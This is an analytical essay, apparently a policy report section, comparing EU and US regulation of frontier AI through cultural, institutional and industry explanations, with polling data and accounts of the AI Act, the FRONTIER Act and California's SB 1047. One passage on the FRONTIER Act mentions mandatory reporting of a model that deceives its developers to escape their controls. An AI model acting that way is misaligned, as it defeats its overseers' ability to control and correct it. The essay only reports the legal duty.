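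His argument supports only a weak form of the cultural explanation, though it is often cited in its favor. A contrast that reversed within a generation cannot come from deep national character. Huq also observes that many of Bradford's American examples date from between the end of the Cold War and the 2008 financial crisis. Both authors may be describing a political period that began around 1990 rather than a tradition.

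Jonathan Wiener and colleagues reached a different result in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). They suspected that scholars had generalized from a few famous disputes, such as those over hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops. Alongside detailed case studies, they therefore sampled 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. On average, neither was more precautionary than the other, although the balance shifted slightly toward Europe after 1990. They differed on particular risks, with Europe more cautious about climate change and toxic chemicals, and the United States more cautious about fine-particle air pollution, smoking and terrorism.

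The two books disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vogel studied risks that caused political conflict, where a switch in position between Europe and the United States would be most visible, while the other book's sample gives obscure and well-known hazards equal weight. Frontier AI is now plainly well known, so Vogel's cases are the closer comparison. But the other book's finding that precaution is selective fits recent American policy better. In June 2026, a federal government opposed to new duties on AI developers issued a national security order on Anthropic's models, which a general American dislike of precaution would not predict.

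### What Europeans and Americans tell pollsters

If public values explain the difference, Europeans should worry more about AI than Americans do, or at least want more regulation. The best comparison of worry suggests that Americans worry more. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, including nine EU members. Respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentage who were mainly concerned and the percentages with "a lot" or "some" trust.

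| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
| Greece | 47 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| Spain | 39 | 55 | 61 | 34 |
| Poland | 37 | 53 | 44 | 37 |
| France | 35 | 47 | 47 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 68 | 68 | 35 |
| Hungary | 33 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Sweden | 31 | 55 | 54 | 25 |
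| Germany | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 |

Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with a median of 35% in the nine EU countries. The interviews outside the United States covered 28,333 adults between January and April 2025. In the United States, 3,605 adults answered the questions on trust in March and 5,023 answered the question on concern in June.

Part of the gap may come from the survey method. Pew interviewed Europeans by telephone, while most Americans answered online, where people may be more willing to give a negative answer. In Australia, which Pew also surveyed online, 49% were mainly concerned, almost the same as in the United States. However, 45% of Canadians, who answered by telephone, were also mainly concerned. These figures do not support the idea that Europe has stricter rules because its people are more afraid of AI.

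American concern about AI has since remained high. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

Americans report wanting the government to regulate AI as well as worrying about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Democrats were the most likely to say so, at 77%, but 53% of Republicans agreed. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a news report on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, more people fear too little AI regulation than too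 much in all 50 states.

Such questions present regulation as having no drawbacks. In spring 2025, Gallup instead had about 3,000 US adults choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that American voters put innovation first, although respondents give up nothing by choosing the slower option in a survey.

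Europeans also want rules. In February 2025 the Commission published a Eurobarometer survey on AI at work, based on about 26,000 interviews from the previous year. In it, 84% agreed that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, and more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively. The questions differ too much from those in the American surveys to show which public wants more regulation, and hardly anyone would object to "careful management". None of these surveys included a question about a law on frontier AI like the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

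Europeans and Americans differ more clearly in whom they trust to regulate AI. Around 70% of Germans and Dutch trust both their own country and the EU to do so effectively, while Americans are split over their own government and trust the EU about as much. Trust also varies within Europe, where Greeks and Italians trust their own countries less than Americans trust theirs.

Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies with party politics. In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. By February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate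 AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, Democrats overtook Republicans as the more skeptical party, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. This shift suggests that Americans' distrust of regulators depends partly on which party holds the presidency and is not a settled national value.

### Democracy and attitudes to AI in 47 countries

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, relates attitudes to AI to countries' political systems. It uses an existing online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. The paper compares each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10, with its average acceptance of AI, trust in AI and view of how trustworthy AI systems are.

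More democratic countries scored lower on all three measures. Before adjustments, each additional point on the democracy score was associated with 0.13 points less acceptance. This fell to about 0.05 once Kiss and Rosa-García accounted for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI. After these adjustments, the result for trust was no longer statistically significant, but the other two remained significant. The pattern also appeared with democracy scores from 2017, before the recent AI boom, so AI's effect on politics is unlikely to fully explain it.

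Because the study correlates country averages and does not compare individuals within a country, it cannot show that the people who value democracy are the ones who distrust AI. Nor can it show that democracy causes the distrust, because something the adjustments miss, such as the kind of AI products people encounter, could produce both. With only 47 countries and ten other factors in the fullest model, there is also little data to separate one influence from another.

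The result is even less informative about Europe and the United States. Much of the variation is between democracies and authoritarian states, although the pattern held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. For two countries one point apart on the index, the fullest model predicts a negligible difference in acceptance. The index also rates the United States below Germany, so the pattern implies slightly warmer attitudes in the United States, but Pew found more concern there. The study also measures acceptance of AI, which is a poor guide to demand for rules, since people may accept a technology because they believe it is regulated.

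### Testing the explanation

American voters say they want AI rules, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. Public values can still explain this if they are weaker or more complicated than survey answers suggest. Voters may favor AI regulation without caring enough to let it decide their vote, and none of these surveys measures whether they do.

Americans may want AI rules but doubt that Washington could write good ones. Their low confidence in government makes this plausible, but 80% of Gallup's respondents still wanted the government to keep safety rules. The EU's AI Act also applies in Greece and Italy, despite public distrust of government there.

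Another defense is that the tradition belongs to lawyers, officials and legislators rather than to voters. American law schools and agencies may teach people to wait for evidence of harm, whatever the public wants. This version fits the restraint that Nelson describes, but a national legal culture cannot explain why some states acted and Congress didn't. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois work under the same constitution and with lawyers from the same schools, and they have passed binding laws on frontier developers.

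Sudden policy changes, such as the revocation of Biden's executive order and the delay to the EU's high-risk rules, are a further problem for this explanation because public attitudes changed much less. Ipsos (2026), an annual survey of 32 countries, reports little change in opinions about AI since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, federal policy moved away from safety rules in 2025 even though the public was more worried about AI than it had been in 2021.

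Bradford anticipated part of this difficulty. In 2023 she thought it plausible that the United States would pass laws closer to the European model, because the American public had already begun to move in that direction. She also listed four possible obstacles. Only one, deeply rooted market values, is a matter of tradition. The others are the technology contest with China, lobbying by technology companies, and a dysfunctional Congress.

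Regulatory tradition explains what the rules protect much better than it explains the absence of a federal statute. It helps to explain why the EU included fundamental rights among the systemic risks of frontier models, while California's frontier law concentrates on catastrophes. Nelson interprets the Biden administration's reliance on existing laws and voluntary commitments as American restraint, but a president who wanted a statute and could not get one through Congress would have done much the same.

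## Lawmaking institutions as the explanation

The institutional explanation is that governments with similar goals end up with different rules because their lawmaking procedures differ. If so, Congress should struggle to pass any major AI law, including one that removes regulation, and the EU should find it easier to regulate than to spend.

### Veto points and the cost of rules

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is the best-known account of why some systems rarely change their laws. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and it makes change harder if the new player wants something the others do not.

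Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10 and current law is at 2. A legislator whose ideal is 5 prefers anything between 2 and 8 to current law, because everything in that range is closer to 5. A legislator whose ideal is 3 accepts only 2 to 4, so the two can agree on a law between 2 and 4. Adding a third legislator whose ideal is 4 doesn't change that range, because this legislator accepts anything from 2 to 6. But if the third legislator's ideal is 1, no new law is acceptable to all three, and the law stays at 2.

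The number of veto points therefore predicts little unless we also know how far apart the actors' positions are. Deadlock leaves existing law in place, whether it is strict or lax. In a country where states already regulate AI, national deadlock leaves the state laws in force.

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, argued in the 1990s that the EU produces so many rules because the Commission cannot gain much influence by spending. The EU's annual budget is only about 1% of its members' combined national income, and the member states control its size. Writing rules costs the Commission little, because companies pay to comply and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Companies that sell across borders may even welcome a European rule if it replaces up to 27 national ones. Congress can spend as well as regulate, as it did when it subsidized chip factories.

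Majone's argument fits the AI Act as a whole better than it fits the Act's chapter on frontier models. The Commission enforces that chapter itself and has had to hire technical staff to do so. Even so, an office of fewer than 200 people costs far less than a serious attempt to subsidize European competitors to OpenAI.

### How the EU passes a law

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, though Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal and amend it. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, and in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw its 2022 draft on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

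Parliament and the Council must approve the same text. Their negotiators usually settle it with the Commission in private meetings called trilogues before the formal votes. The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population.

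That last condition mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models underlying products such as ChatGPT. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population but still needed a fourth government to block the Act. The negotiators compromised, all 27 governments endorsed the result in February 2024, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

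The choice of legal basis also shaped the Act. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests mainly on the power to harmonize national laws, in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Measures under this article need only a qualified majority in the Council, while EU tax laws need unanimity. Article 114 measures must also genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that failed this test. A law that mainly sets common requirements for products is less vulnerable to such a challenge than a general charter of rights for people affected by AI.

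Harmonization also settles whether central law should displace state or national law, a question that has divided Congress. The AI Act's first recital says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. European lawmakers argued over exceptions, but displacing national law was part of the Act's purpose from the start.

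### How Congress passes a law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further. Each bill first goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether to take it up. If a House committee approves it, the House leadership decides whether it gets a floor vote. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president can veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends must start again.

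One exception to the 60-vote threshold is reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions from these bills if they have no effect on spending or revenue, or only an incidental one.

Although the EU has plenty of veto points and its law had to satisfy far more governments, Parliament and the Council ordinarily work through a Commission proposal. In Congress, a committee chair or Speaker can stop a bill simply by not scheduling it. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats, who could not schedule votes themselves, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

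### Two failed attempts to block state laws

The first major fight over AI legislation in the current Congress was about stopping regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. As Hung (2026) points out, the bill would have blocked state laws that agreed with federal policy as well as those that conflicted with it, and it provided no federal oversight in their place.

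Because the budget bill went through reconciliation, the Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and forced a vote on removing the provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the rest of the bill became law three days later.

This vote fits poorly with the institutional explanation. Reconciliation had removed the 60-vote threshold, and Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium could have survived without any Democratic votes. It failed because too many Republicans opposed it. The margin overstates how many did, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

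Republicans tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language to block the state laws. This time they tried to add it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Attaching a disputed provision to such a bill is a common way around veto points, because opponents must then threaten the whole bill to stop it. The provision's supporters nevertheless gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

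In both cases Congress did not change existing law, as Tsebelis's theory predicts. The simple theory that American institutions favor industry would have predicted a moratorium.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to turn its National Policy Framework into law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

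The draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Both the ban and the new duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

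*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the bargain. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

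The draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and workforce programs, so as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said at the time. Saxena's article gives 11 as both the number of bills in the package and the number the committee approved, so the exact count is uncertain.

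The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers as follows, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years.

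| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; undergo an annual outside audit; register with the government |
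| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model provisionally for 45 days or, after a written finding, for a renewable period of 90 days.

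Developers must report incidents that include theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

The coverage of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be easier to narrow than to widen. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models below 10^26 operations. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold in either direction without a new statute, although Parliament or the Council can object.

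### Preemption and the latest rewrite

The July bill displaced fewer state laws than the June draft because its preemption clause covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be difficult to pass. His praise appears in Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments, but several of the supporters it quoted also wanted changes.

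ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, objected that the preemption clause no longer had an expiry date. The clause would also take effect immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might answer to neither a state auditor nor a working federal one.

In July, Trahan and Obernolte both presented the bill as a single national standard. Trahan switched to floor preemption in the summary she published on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Her version would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and allow federal officials to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

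Politico reported that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. H.R. 9925 itself went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on the combined package in December.

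As of 4 December, members of Congress had not agreed on preemption or on the core of a federal law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They also disagree about who should write the law. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

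The rewrite makes the bill more attractive to the next House majority but may lose the Republican votes it needs. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and then the signature of a president who wants a light national standard. If the House majority insists on a floor, it could easily end up with no federal law, which would also leave the state laws in place.

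### Why the states act first

When Congress does not act, states can usually legislate on their own, because the US Constitution leaves them general power to protect public health and safety. Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, and one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast. These figures include laws on many subjects other than frontier models.

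Having many legislatures also means that a bill's defeat in one state does not stop the others. The White House helped defeat Utah's bill, but that had no effect on Illinois. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it and told a panel on 1 December that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

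State AI laws could make a federal law either harder or easier to pass. In early 2025, when there were almost no rules in place, even a weak federal law would have added some. By late 2026, any federal law that displaces state rules would remove existing protections from people in three large states, which gives their representatives a reason to oppose it. But having laws in several states also gives companies that want uniform rules a stronger reason to want Congress to act.

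### What a president can do without Congress

A committee or a group of 41 senators can block a bill in Congress but not an executive order, so presidents issue orders for much the same reason that activity moves to the states. But an order can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. Biden's reporting requirement for developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

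Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress override state law, but a president's order alone does not. President Trump's December 2025 order therefore targets state laws indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. Whether the president may attach such a condition to money that Congress has already approved is open to challenge, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

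Federal agencies face similar limits. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that existing federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. In a policy statement, the agency tells companies how it interprets the law, but a court can interpret it differently.

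Legal threats can still push a state to change its law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and the state rewrote it before a judge had ruled on either challenge. A state with a small legal budget may prefer to change its law rather than defend it, even if it would probably win.

The FRONTIER Act would limit the president as well as the states. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, which developers could appeal in court. Whether this would prevent another order like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would depend on how far a court distinguished catastrophic risk from other national security grounds.

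### When the same institutions move quickly

Procedure does not by itself determine how quickly the EU passes laws. The Commission, Parliament and the Council handled the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus under the same voting rules, but the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the Digital Omnibus took about eight months.

Part of the difference is that the Omnibus was a much smaller text. It also had a deadline, because without the Omnibus the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards that companies needed were ready. This is compatible with Tsebelis's theory, because actors will accept more compromises when the alternative to agreement is worse. But the veto points did not change, so in his model the speed comes from what the actors wanted and what would happen if they failed to agree. The Omnibus is harder to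 explain with Majone's argument, because writing rules cost the Commission as little in 2025 as in 2021, yet it proposed delaying them.

Congress can also move quickly. In 2024 it took seven weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The bill passed four months after it was reintroduced in January, and only two House members voted against it.

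The FRONTIER Act is also narrow, but unlike those laws it has a preemption clause, so members who vote for it would be giving up their own states' safety rules in exchange for federal ones.

A closer comparison is a permitting bill from the same Congress that would speed up approval of data centers and energy projects on federal land. It passed the Senate on 20 November 2026 by 62 votes to 33, with support from 14 Democrats and one independent, despite opposition from environmental groups and many Native American tribes. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step forward* (2026) reports that the House had begun debating it by 1 December. The 60-vote threshold did not stop senators from passing a bill that helps the industry build, while the bill on the safety of the industry's models had not reached the floor of either chamber.

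The Senate's threshold explains even less about the House, which has no such rule. Republicans controlled the House throughout 2025 and 2026, and a majority that wanted binding rules for frontier developers could have passed a bill even if the Senate then rejected it. AP's reporting suggests a simpler reason for the delay, that Republican leaders concentrated on supporting innovation.

The next Congress will be a better test of the institutional explanation, because the House majority will want safeguards, but the Senate threshold and the president's veto will remain. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect the president to sign one.

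## Industry interests as the explanation

Republican leaders in the House did not need Democratic votes to pass safeguards for frontier models in 2025 and 2026, but brought none to the floor. One possible reason is that most of the companies that would have paid for those safeguards are American. If governments regulate according to where companies are based, the EU could act early because it had few frontier developers of its own to burden.

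### Who bears the cost

A rule on frontier models costs developers money, and some of that loss reaches the places where they employ people and pay taxes, but the rule protects anyone a model might harm, wherever they live. Suppose a rule costs developers $100 million a year and gives each of two jurisdictions protection worth $60 million. If 90% of the cost falls on the first jurisdiction, the rule leaves it $30 million worse off and the second $50 million better off. The first government would then oppose a rule that is worth having overall, even if both governments held the same values and agreed about the danger.

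Companies also organize more easily than the public. A few developers may each lose millions from a strict rule and can afford lobbyists, while each person the rule protects gains too little to spend much time on it.

The EU is the second kind of jurisdiction. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites figures from the Draghi report showing that 73% of foundation models (large general-purpose models) since 2017 have come from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. California is the first kind. Its governor said in 2024 that it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

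If these differences explain how governments regulate, the EU should be strict with frontier developers but more lenient when a rule burdens its own banks and manufacturers. Within the EU, the countries with ambitious developers should resist regulation most. California should be the American state most reluctant to regulate, and states without developers should be the most willing.

### What companies told the Commission

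The explanation assumes that businesses want weaker rules than other groups. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) tested this assumption with responses to a consultation the Commission held between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The sample has 505 responses from organizations in the EU, 201 of them from companies and business associations. Respondents rated their concerns about AI, and the importance of mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores that the study's statistical model predicts.

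| Type of organization | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organization | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else did, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Such requirements were easy to support in 2020, when there was no text to comply with. In June 2023, after Parliament adopted its position on the Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde".

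The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Tallberg and colleagues had expected this because companies in those countries have more to gain from a permissive European market, while other groups there are more likely to have already encountered AI's problems. A large AI industry may therefore strengthen both demand for regulation and opposition to it, which complicates the predictions for California.

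The data cover what organizations wanted but not whether they got it. They also predate ChatGPT, and only about a quarter of the businesses were technology companies, so the data are weak evidence of what frontier developers thought.

### Regulation as a way to build a market

So far the argument treats regulation purely as a cost. Two scholars of the EU's proposal give industry a different role.

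Ronit Justo-Hanani traces the EU's AI policy from 2017 to the 2021 proposal in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform*. She reconstructs the sequence of decisions from documents and checks how well the outcome matches the predictions of three theories, which focus on global economic competition, the EU's institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors such as companies and consumer groups. She concludes that all three factors shaped the reform as the EU defined the problem, set the agenda and made decisions.

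If she is right, looking for a single cause is a mistake. But an account in which all three causes matter is hard to refute and gives little help in predicting what the EU will do when they conflict. Her study also covers a proposal that did not yet mention general-purpose models.

Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, gives the most weight to economic competition. Her chapter *The Politics of Regulating Artificial Intelligence Technologies* uses the idea of the "competition state", a state that organizes its policies, including regulation, around making its economy competitive. She applies this idea to the AI Act in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”* (2024), using policy documents and interviews with experts in the Commission and its advisory group on AI.

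Regine Paul argues that the Commission used the risk categories to create a product, in addition to their usual purpose of matching rules to measured dangers. The Commission could ban a few uses, promise tight control of others, and present what remained as a European brand of trustworthy AI. A hospital that hesitates to buy diagnostic software might buy it once the law guarantees certain checks. European companies gain an advantage over American and Chinese competitors if they learn to meet those requirements first. The University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act* describes this advantage as part of the EU's purpose.

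Other writers find an economic purpose in the rules. *The European Union's AI Act Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025) lists a single European market and a first-mover advantage among the Act's aims, along with protecting European values. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* adds the aim of constraining large technology companies while helping smaller ones.

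Paul's reading explains why the EU regulated uses of AI by its own companies at all, which the simple cost argument cannot. But a government pursuing competitiveness might either adopt strict rules to build trust or drop them to cut costs, and the reading doesn't explain when the Commission will prefer trust to lower costs. The EU's later change of course makes this gap more serious.

### France, Germany and Italy in November 2023

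The clearest European test of this explanation came in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules for foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Despite the word "mandatory", companies could choose whether to sign, and the rules would bind only those that did, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported. No sanctions would apply at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) adds that the three governments objected to introducing "untested norms".

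Two of these countries had developers with frontier ambitions. Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, lobbied against the binding rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and held shares in the company. The episode fits the prediction that countries with developers will resist regulation most. Independent experts opposed the three governments, and some wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the rules would be a historic failure.

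Two details fit the industry explanation less well. Italy signed the paper although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral. The three governments also wanted the codes to cover small providers as well as large ones, while an alternative under discussion would have put the strictest duties only on the biggest providers, most of them American. According to Reuters, the governments feared that exempting European providers would make customers trust them less. That concern resembles Paul's argument that rules can help sell a product, although the governments wanted rules without penalties.

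They did not get what they asked for, because the compromise of December 2023 made the duties binding. According to *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Friedl and Gil Gasiola, 2024), the vote of the member states' representatives on 2 February 2024 ended fears that the three would still block the Act. But the compromise did benefit European developers. The duties on systemic risk began at 10^25 operations, a level that probably only a few American models reached at the time. Developers that release their models openly, as Mistral often did, were exempt from some of the first-tier duties.

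Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This annoyed members of Parliament, who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies. The deal shows that a company's nationality is weak evidence of whose interests it will serve, though it does not prove that the governments had been insincere.

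The dispute supports a modest version of the industry explanation. Where developers are based helps predict which governments objected and who ended up paying, but it does not explain why three of the EU's largest members failed to keep the rules voluntary.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have covered models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, as well as modified versions of them if the changes cost $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

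The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it.

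Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Supporters of the industry explanation can cite the third paragraph of *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), which listed the state's 32 leading companies and described Californians as "stewards and innovators" with a responsibility to regulate the industry. Newsom never wrote that the bill would drive companies away. That argument would have been weak, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving to Texas.

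He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he rejected the view that California should leave AI regulation to Washington, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

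A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the setting in which people use them. If the threshold had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. But SB 53 put a lighter burden on developers because it left out the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and much of the liability. This comparison is the best evidence that the companies' objections mattered more to Newsom than his veto letter suggests.

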